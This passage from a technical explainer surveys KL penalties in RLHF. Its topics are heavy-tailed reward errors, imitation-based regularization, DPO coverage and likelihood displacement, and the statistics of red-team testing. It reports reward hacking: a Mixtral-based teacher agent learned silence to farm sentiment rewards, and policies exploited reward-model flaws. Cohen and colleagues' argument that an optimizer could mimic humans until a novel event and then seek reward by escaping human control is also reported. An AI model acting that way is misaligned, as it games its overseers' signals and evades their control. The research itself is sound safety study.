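Light-tailed error is safer when it is independent of true value. In that case, if true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true value of the optimal policy grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of true value. In one of their counterexamples, only mediocre answers have errors, and those errors are light-tailed and average zero. Selecting the highest proxy scores then yields mediocre answers, because an extreme score is more likely to come from a large error on a mediocre answer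 than from real excellence. They suspect that a similar dependence explains why Gao's group saw over-optimization.

The theorem proves that catastrophic policies exist, but training won't necessarily produce them. Reward and KL divergence could both grow, and the answers might improve as a result. Kwa and colleagues think failure is more likely when developers hold KL divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its reward by making the errors larger and the ordinary answers worse.

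A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an informal version of the argument, objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme rewards to learn such a policy, and that developers could easily spot them as outliers. The reply was that detection would be difficult but not impossible, and that the main concern was future training methods, under which a system might learn to seek rewards it had never received or optimize in ways people could not inspect.

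Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring sequences found nothing close to catastrophic. If a policy used the best sequence 1 percent of the time, its KL divergence would be 13.35 nats and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail at higher scores.

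In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later created heavy-tailed rewards on purpose. They raised the size of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of answers but exaggerates the extremes. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards with a KL penalty. As the model moved away from the reference model, its score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. In a second experiment, a policy learned to produce token sequences that exploit flaws in a reward model, and this exploitation itself produced the heavy tail. The policy's score from an independent reward model again rose and then fell.

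In both experiments, the decline disappeared when Zhang and colleagues replaced KL with *Rényi divergence* of order 2 or higher. KL is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio. Order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average ratio, so a few very large ratios increase it much more. Under an order-2 budget of 10 nats, the one-in-a-billion event can reach a probability of at most 0.5 percent, compared with 52 percent under KL. An order-2 budget of 0.1 nats limits it to 0.001 percent.

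Bounding the reward is a simpler remedy. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) transforms the training signal to lie between 0 and 1, which limits how large its errors can be. Kwa and colleagues point out a drawback in tasks where extreme outcomes matter. An agent that trades stocks under a clipped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

### When the reference model is an imitation

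*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) assumes that utility lies between 0 and 1 and that people can be trusted to avoid certain bad outcomes. A problem remains even with this bound on reward, because developers can't compute a policy's KL divergence from people. They compute it instead from a model that has learned to predict what people do.

Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be near an imitator that is near a person and still be far from the person. Suppose that a person never takes a certain action, an imitator takes it once in a billion times, and a policy takes it half the time. The KL divergence of the person from the imitator is a billionth of a nat, so the imitation is almost perfect. The policy's divergence from the imitator is 9.7 nats, which fits within a budget of 10, but its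 divergence from the person is infinite.

The imitator can make this error even if its training has no defect. Cohen and colleagues consider a Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of many hypotheses about the person, weighting each by its plausibility given the data. A careful imitator of this kind can't rule out that the person would act differently in a situation that has never occurred. To make the argument exact, they use Solomonoff induction, an idealized method whose hypotheses are all possible prediction programs. A program of L bits starts with a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so shorter programs get more initial weight.

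For any program that predicts the person well, there is another that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event E occurs, then searches for actions that bring near-maximal reward. Data from before E cannot distinguish the two. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight is 2^(−Δ) times that of the first. Since every program has such a counterpart, the imitator gives any course of reward-seeking actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the search would give it. The ratio of the search's probability to the imitator's is therefore at most 2^Δ, so the KL divergence is at most Δ ln 2 nats.

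With Δ = 30, the limit on KL divergence is 20.8 nats for the period after the event, however long it lasts. Almost all of the divergence arises when an optimizer switches from copying the imitator to seeking reward, because after a few reward-seeking actions the imitator gives more weight to the programs that predicted them and assigns a higher probability to further ones. An optimizer could therefore copy the imitator with zero KL divergence until a simple unprecedented event occurred, then switch. If near-maximal reward required escaping human control, even people who would never do so could not prevent the switch by supplying more examples of their behavior.

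More data would rule out only events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the arrival of the trillionth time step is unprecedented when it happens, but a few words are enough to describe it.

The theorem's guarantee depends heavily on the size of Δ, which includes descriptions of the event and the utility function, a number that sets the target reward, and the code for the search. Cohen and colleagues expect that code to be short. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the theorem would guarantee only that the reward-seeking policy fits within 693 nats, not that it fits within a budget of 20.

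They still prefer KL to total variation distance. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets a policy take an action 1 percent of the time even if the reference model never takes it. They also prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximize expected utility, even when the reference model copies the trusted person perfectly.

### The silent teacher

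Cohen and colleagues tested whether an actual language model shows part of this pattern. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model trained only to predict text. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier rated its sentiment from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Mixtral was also the reference model.

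The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty per token, but it was either too weak once the agent found a rewarding strategy or too strong for the agent to learn anything. They then built the limit into the network. At every token, the program computed the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary and mixed the agent's probabilities with Mixtral's to stay within a total budget for the episode. They ran three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

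With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier rated each empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and hence more rewards, into the 256-token episode. With 10 nats, it kept the double spacing and only partly succeeded in producing silence. In both cases, most of the KL divergence occurred in the first few replies, after which Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue.

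GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually chose the one from the less optimized teacher. For each pair of teachers, the table shows how often it chose the first teacher's transcript, with margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
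| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that human teachers stay silent like this even once in 22,000 conversations (about e¹⁰). If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from human behavior while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. This is their judgment, as they did not search the training data for silent teachers.

The researchers also doubled the length of the episodes without changing the total KL budget, which halved the KL divergence allowed per token. Empty teacher replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A low average per token is therefore a poor measure of how far behavior has changed, and they advise developers to consider the total KL divergence.

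The experiment does not verify one step of the argument. The theory predicts that nearly optimal behavior is simple because a short program can search for it, but silence would be simple under any reward. The experiment did show that the agent could redirect an imitator into a simple pattern and keep it there with little further KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and say current systems are too weak to test the full theory.

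The theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly and nobody uses to train language models. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their negative result. They argue that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about real learners as they become more careful and open-minded. But this argument doesn't prove the result for neural networks, which might give an unprecedented switch far less probability than 2^(−Δ), or far more. The Mixtral experiment provides evidence from only one model and one task.

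### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian average with a *pessimistic* imitator. It keeps a set of hypotheses that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two hypotheses remain. One gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The imitator uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.8. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a person what to do.

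If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from the person, so a policy that stays within a KL budget against the imitator also stays within it against the person, and gives zero probability to any action the person would never take. The true description stays in the set with any chosen level of confidence if it was among the original hypotheses and the rule for dropping hypotheses is cautious enough.

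This approach requires human labor whenever the imitator asks for help. An earlier theorem shows that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all time steps, is finite, so the probability tends toward zero. But it can fall slowly. If the probability at step t were t^(−0.4), the imitator would ask about 6,600 times in the first million steps, and the total would grow without limit.

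No one knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same hypothesis. They add that staying close to human behavior could also prevent a system from finding better solutions than people can. The single-event bound still applies, so if people do something once in a billion times, a policy within 10 nats of them could do it half the time.

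### Regularizing the states a policy reaches

In longer tasks, a policy can also reach unfamiliar situations through familiar actions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a diabetes treatment simulator where the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

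They therefore compare *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of time that it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting less. Their penalty is the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average density ratio of the two occupancy measures minus 1. Suppose that proxy and true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy. Then they prove that

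true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the reference policy and in units of the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under it. With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1.5, a χ² of 4 guarantees a true gain of 0.70. At a χ² of 20 the bound is −0.50, so the policy might be worse than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can provide a lower bound of this kind.

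The chi-squared penalty also limits rare events more tightly. With a χ² of 4, an event that has a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference can have a probability of at most one in 16,000 under the policy. But if the reference imitates people, the penalty still only limits how often the policy does something people never do, without ruling it out.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, and higher is better. In the chatbot task, each answer counts as a single action, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent.

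| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The clearest improvement over KL came in glucose control, where changing the states matters most. In the chatbot task, the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds under KL. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which would be hard for a developer to find without observing the true reward. The strength given by the theory depends on r, which also involves the true reward.

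Measuring occupancy is harder than comparing action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to distinguish states visited by the policy from those visited by the reference, and estimate the density ratio from its output. A rare state with a very large ratio can dominate the χ² divergence without appearing in the sample. Kwa and colleagues note that using KL on occupancy instead does not avoid the heavy-tail problem.

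Staying near a reference policy can also block useful improvements. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that needs no reference policy and instead screens the agent's experience. When a new experience has an unexpected reward, the method simulates further training with and without it, and rejects the experience if including it lowers the return predicted by the agent's current estimates. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the agent ended up performing about as well as one trained on the true reward. The method needs initial data free of reward hacking and extra computation for each check, and its guarantee depends on how accurate the agent's estimates are.

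Other work tries to reduce errors in the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model not to overrate unfamiliar answers, and its policies performed better without a KL penalty than with one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* favors solutions where small parameter changes have little effect, because the reward model tends to be more accurate there. It also reports better results than with a KL penalty. But without a KL penalty or budget, the single-event bound no longer applies.

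## What happens to answers that the preference data never contain?

Many developers train on a fixed set of preferences without sampling new answers from the model. Each comparison contains only two answers, and the loss does not constrain the probabilities of any others. In experiments, some of those other answers became more likely, including harmful ones that the developers wanted to discourage.

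### How direct preference optimization works

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, an answer y⁺ that a judge preferred and an answer y⁻ that the judge rejected. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of such choices, y⁺ wins with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For example, an answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 percent of the time.

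Reinforcement learning from human feedback first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the two steps into a method known as DPO. They start from the exact optimum of the KL-penalized reward, π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, and solve it for the reward:

r(y) = β ln [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β ln Z

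Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference r(y⁺) − r(y⁻). Putting the policy under training in place of π* gives the loss for one pair:

loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − β ln [π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)])

Training with this loss needs neither a reward model nor fresh answers, so DPO takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. However, Z was the only part of the formula that involved answers outside the pair. Once it cancels, the loss depends only on the two answers in the pair.

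Suppose that in the locked-door example the data contain only one comparison, in which a judge preferred the general explanation to the refusal. Nobody rated the step-by-step instructions. The table gives the loss for four policies with β = 0.5. The optimum is the optimal policy for rewards of 0, 1 and −1.

| Policy | Refusal | General explanation | Step-by-step instructions | DPO loss | KL from reference (nats) |
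|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Optimum | 0.172 | 0.827 | 0.0004 | 0.313 | 0.41 |
| Policy A | 0.034 | 0.166 | 0.80 | 0.313 | 3.27 |
| Policy B | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.96 | 0.121 | 4.29 |

Policy A has the same loss as the optimum because both favor the explanation over the refusal by the same margin. Policy B has an even lower loss, although the preferred answer has only a tenth of its original probability. More comparisons of the same two answers would not distinguish policy A from the optimum. If the explanation won 73 percent of them, both would have the lowest possible average loss. A KL penalty computed on fresh answers would immediately reveal the problem in both A and B, because most of those answers would be instructions with a log-ratio above 4.

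### Covering every answer or only nearby policies

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail in this way even when it has learned the rewards of the observed answers almost perfectly. In their construction, the reward implied by the policy, β ln(π/π_ref), is too low by a small amount δ on every answer the reference model can give. Those answers then have e^(−δ/β) times the probability they should have, and the remaining probability goes to an answer the reference model cannot give. With δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, that answer gets 39 percent of the probability.

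In the proof, the reference model gives the extra answer zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite. A softmax model would give the answer a positive probability, perhaps one in a trillion. The answer would then contribute 10.5 nats to the KL divergence, but its reward error would add only about 10⁻¹¹ to the average squared error under the reference model. A test of reward accuracy on the reference model's answers would not detect this error.

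Their two main theorems compare DPO with reinforcement learning that samples from the policy and penalizes KL. Let ε be the average squared reward error on answers from the reference model. The shortfall in penalized reward is then at most a constant times

C_global √ε for DPO, and C_local √ε for reinforcement learning

where C_global is the largest density ratio for any policy and C_local is the largest for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. DPO needs global coverage because nothing limits the implied reward of an answer it never sees. A separate reward model usually has bounded outputs, often because engineers clip them. If they lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the optimal policy is at most 2R/β, so policies further away don't matter.

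For a language model, though, local coverage can be almost as hard to satisfy as global coverage. Song and colleagues point out that a policy with limited reverse KL can still have an exponentially large density ratio. If the KL divergence is K and the policy gives an answer with probability q, the ratio can be about e^(K/q), which is about 10⁴³ at K = 1 and q = 0.01. For answers of 100 tokens, C_global is at least 10⁴⁷⁰. A policy within 20 nats of the reference could give the reference's least likely answer a probability of 1.9 percent, so C_local is at least 10⁴⁶⁸.

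The bounded reward offers more protection than the KL limit, but only at the exact optimum. There, with R = 1 and β = 0.1, no density ratio exceeds 485 million.

Song and colleagues propose a hybrid called HyPO. Each training step computes the DPO loss on stored pairs, then samples new answers from the current policy and uses them to penalize its KL divergence. The new answers need no labels. In a summarization task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 nats and raised the win rate, judged by GPT-4, from 42.2 to 46.4 percent. With 2.8 billion parameters, KL fell from 69.0 to 49.0 nats and the win rate rose from 44.4 to 50.5 percent. HyPO still won less often than PPO.

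### DPO and PPO in early experiments

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove that any policy PPO can reach by optimizing a reward model fitted to the preference data also minimizes the DPO loss. Some policies that minimize the DPO loss can't be reached by PPO this way, because they favor answers the reference model never gives. They tested this on a small problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers, where the data covered only some prompt-answer pairs. DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting the error.

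They then trained Llama 2 7B, an openly available model, to put safety before helpfulness. Separate models scored the results. The table shows helpfulness relative to Beaver, another openly available model.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe answers from the dataset | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
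| Same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly generated and labeled answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers brought the reference model closer to the source of the preference data, and the safety rate rose by 16 points. Fresh answers helped more, which fits the coverage explanation, although each round also required new labels from a reward model. On a set of programming contests, DPO lowered the success rate from 15.2 percent to zero and often produced meaningless code, while PPO reached 22.4 percent. Xu and colleagues did not track which answers gained probability in these larger experiments, so poor coverage is a plausible but unproven cause of the failures.

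### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a decline in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. It is benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as a different spelling of the same word, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

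To study it in the simplest case, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, and most of the probability gains they reported were for variants such as "yes". When the smaller OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

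This happens because a model scores each token by multiplying its internal state by that token's vector, and related words tend to have related vectors. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the internal state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose each vector is a single number for how negative the word is, with −2 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". The difference is then −1, so a training step changes the three scores in proportion to 2, −1 and −2. "No" rises relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" rises relative to both. This simplified example leaves out the changes that training makes to the token vectors.

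For longer answers, displacement also depends on the model's internal states. Razin and colleagues measure how similar the two answers in a pair are with the CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) score. They add up the model's internal states along each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the score's range. Sets with higher scores always produced more displacement, but the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict it.

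The safety experiment began with chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. For each request, the researchers drew two answers from the model and marked refusals as better than compliance. In over 70 percent of cases, both answers were refusals. After DPO training on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates on test prompts fell similarly. Because the models generated the answers themselves, a mismatch between the data and the reference model could not explain the result.

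Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a loss term for imitating preferred answers also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. Most high-scoring pairs consisted of two refusals or two compliant answers. Xu and colleagues had improved safety by removing similar pairs, in which both answers were safe or both unsafe, but they attributed the gain to less noise and controversy in the data.

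A fall in the probability of both answers in a pair can also be a good sign. Song and colleagues simulated 100 answers with shared features and compared only 50 of them, leaving out the best one. DPO lowered the probability of the preferred answers in the data but raised that of the best answer, because what it learned about the features carried over. In a second simulation, the data covered half of 500 answers that shared no features. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half without any information about their quality. Both simulations used the same loss, and the results differed only because the learner generalized differently.

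Displacement has remained a research problem since these 2024 experiments. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep similar pairs but use them differently. Their method tries small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each one makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, so widening the gap between them is no longer enough. It then combines the results into an update. An online version also uses fresh, unlabeled answers to limit reverse KL. Win rates improved on models from five families, and measurements on individual pairs were consistent with less displacement. The guarantee for the online version still assumes local coverage, which they describe as "not implied by the KL constraint".

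### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether offline methods fail because the data lack information or because the algorithms use it badly. They conclude that better algorithms can do much more with the same data. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO takes the logarithm of a density ratio z, χPO uses

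φ(z) = z + ln z

The added z corresponds to a chi-squared penalty on the policy's answers. For rewards between 0 and R, this penalty limits the optimal policy's density ratio to about 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) under KL alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 21 and 490 million.

This slower growth allows a guarantee based on *single-policy coverage*, which requires the data to cover only the policy that serves as the standard of comparison. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the policy's average density ratio. In the locked-door example it is 1.8 for the optimum but 100 for a policy that always gives the instructions. Guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy, whereas with a suitable β the shortfall of χPO in average reward is at most a constant times

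V e^(2R) √(C ln(N/δ) / n)

except with probability δ. Here C is the coverage of the comparison policy, N is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of pairs, and V limits how much β φ(z) can vary between answers. Since the reference model covers itself perfectly, with C = 1, the result also implies that χPO will not be much worse than the reference on average, given enough data. But "enough" can be a great deal. At R = 5, the factor e^(2R) is 22,000, and the required number of pairs grows with its square.

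In the locked-door example, χPO distinguishes the optimum, which has a loss of 0.137, from policy A, which has a loss of 0.267. But policy B, which gives the instructions 96 percent of the time, has a lower loss than either, at 0.116. The χPO loss alone therefore doesn't rule out a shift to the unseen answer.

The theorem also relies on V, a limit on how much β φ(z) can vary between answers, whether or not they appear in the data. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 instead of −1, 0 and 1, the optimum is the same and V can be 4. Policy A exceeds this limit, because its β φ(z) varies by 43.6. With DPO's logarithm, it would vary by only 3.6. Huang and colleagues say developers can measure and control V, for example by clipping. But their algorithm applies clipping only to answers in the data, so for other answers the limit remains an assumption about the network.

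They also prove that adding a term for imitating the reference model's answers does not give DPO the same guarantee, unless the set of possible policies has a convexity property that language models lack. Their positive result for χPO requires preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. For more general preferences, they show that single-policy coverage is not enough for any algorithm.

### How much offline data a KL-penalized learner needs

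Theorists have since found much better rates for a different measure of success, the reward minus the KL penalty. The amount of data needed to get within ε of the best policy can then grow as 1/ε, instead of the 1/ε² that is usual without the penalty, so reducing the shortfall from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 10 times as much data instead of 100. The 1/ε rate does not apply to the unpenalized reward that χPO's guarantee covers.

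The first results of this kind required data that covered all policies. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) reduces the requirement to single-policy coverage and proves that the amount of data needed must grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient. With strongly convex penalties, such as chi-squared, this dependence disappears. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the 1/ε rate for forward KL. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja et al., 2025) obtains the same rate for preference comparisons, even when a privacy mechanism randomly flips some of the labels.

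For a finite list of K answers that a learner must assess one by one, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) settles the best possible rate. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples is

K C / (ε · max{ε, β})

The faster rate therefore appears only when ε is smaller than β. For a language model, the number of answers, K, is so large that the formula is useless. Wu and colleagues replace K with the logarithm of the effective number of candidate reward functions, which can be far smaller. They must then assume that the true reward is among the candidates, which is an assumption about generalization.

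Many of these algorithms use *pessimism*, meaning they lower the estimated reward of answers with little data. This can matter even when the data cover the best policy well. Suppose, for example, that one common answer has 99 percent of the reference probability and always earns a reward of 0.5. A thousand rare answers share the remaining 1 percent equally, and each earns a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. In 10,000 samples, about nine of the rare answers will appear exactly once and earn 1.

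A learner that uses these estimates without correction, with β = 0.05, multiplies the probability of the nine lucky answers by e²⁰ and that of the common answer by e¹⁰, then rescales. The lucky answers end up with two thirds of the probability, and the true average reward drops from almost 0.5 to 0.23. A pessimistic learner subtracts a large margin from any answer that appears only once in the data, so it keeps the common answer.

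*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) proves that failures of this general kind occur when β is small and many actions are rare, and that a pessimistic method avoids them. Song and colleagues had conjectured that a KL penalty alone is not enough under single-policy coverage. Liu's result supports this conjecture for learning from observed rewards, but not yet for learning from preferences.

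Learning without pessimism is possible, but the known guarantees can be very weak. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) proves a 1/ε rate for a simple method, but the data requirement contains the factor e^(H(H+1)/β), where H is the number of steps and the reward per step is at most 1. For ten steps and β = 0.1, this factor is about 10⁴⁷⁸. Adding pessimism removes it. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the simpler method needs that much data.

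Coverage also depends on the source of the data. If the reference model generated them, they always cover the KL-penalized optimum to some degree, because the optimum gives positive probability only to answers that the reference model can produce. Liu notes that, for text generation, the density-ratio limit on the exact optimum also limits how poor this coverage can be. Hao and colleagues note that this automatic coverage disappears when the data come from a different policy, as when developers reuse a public preference dataset. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers. This reduces the mismatch but gives the model no information about answers that the dataset lacks.

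## What does a red-team search that finds no failures show?

A red-team search that finds no failures shows that failures are probably rare among prompts like the ones testers drew. It puts no limit on the failure rate for other kinds of prompt. Developers rely heavily on tests of the finished model because training can leave so many prompts and answers unconstrained.

### The rule of three

Suppose that testers draw n prompts independently from some distribution and get one answer to each. If the model fails on a share p of such draws, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability equals 5 percent:

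(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 520 prompts without a failure the bound is 0.57 percent, and after 10,000 it is 0.03 percent.

The 95 percent is how often the test would find at least one failure in a model whose failure rate is exactly 3/n, not the probability that the model is safe. If a developer tested 20 such models, about one would pass without a failure.

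The rule also requires independent draws. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of independent prompts. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule also doesn't apply if a developer has trained the model on failures from an earlier round and then runs the same prompts again, because those prompts are no longer fresh draws.

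### Use outside the tested distribution

Now suppose that a share w of real use lies outside the distribution that the testers sampled. The failure rate in use is

(1 − w) × (rate on tested kinds of prompt) + w × (rate on untested kinds)

If a test of n prompts finds no failures, it limits the failure rate on the kinds of prompts it covered to about 3/n, but the rate on other kinds could be as high as 1. If those other kinds make up a share w of real use, the bound on the overall failure rate is about 3/n + w. With n = 10,000 and w = 0.1 percent, the bound is 0.13 percent, and more than three quarters of that comes from the untested share. Testing a million prompts instead would lower the bound only to 0.1003 percent.

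Testers rarely know w. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on failures in use. All the failures might lie in a region that contains almost all real prompts but that the test almost never samples. One possible assumption is a limit on the density ratio, meaning that no prompt is more than M times as common in use as in the test. The bound then becomes 3M/n, which is 3 percent for M = 100 and n = 10,000. Like the coverage conditions on training data, this assumption fails if some prompts occur in use but never in the test.

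Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a limit for situations that are rare in testing and common in use. One of the examples is a self-driving car that developers test mostly on clear roads and a customer drives in a snowy region. Consider two versions of the car's software that behave identically except in snow, where one always fails and the other never does. Let snow make up a share ε of the test drives and δ of the customer's trips. With m test drives, the chance that none has snow is (1 − ε)^m, and such a test can't distinguish the two versions. Any method of estimating the customer's risk from the test must then have an average error of at least

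(δ/4)(1 − ε)^m

on one of the two versions. If snow occurs in one test drive in 100,000 and on half of the customer's trips, the error after 10,000 test drives is at least 11 percentage points. Getting even one snowy drive with 95 percent probability would take about 300,000 drives, which is the rule of three again. This limit applies to testers who see only a system's outputs, and those who can examine a network's internals have other options.

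Some evidence suggests that public tests differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. The test prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the users' queries. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow the same comparison for deliberate misuse. People who adapt their prompts to a model's answers do not draw from any fixed distribution, so a bound for one distribution may not hold against them.

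Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81 percent test only risks that their designers defined in advance. Most report a pass or fail rate that doesn't account for how often each kind of request occurs in practice. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of real queries. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1 percent of test requests for hateful content and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content. Hateful requests made up 0.14 percent of a collection of real conversations, and sexual requests made up 5.9 percent. If the test requests are typical of their categories, this implies about 7 failures per 100,000 queries for hateful content and about 900 for sexual content.

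### How far a clean result can move belief

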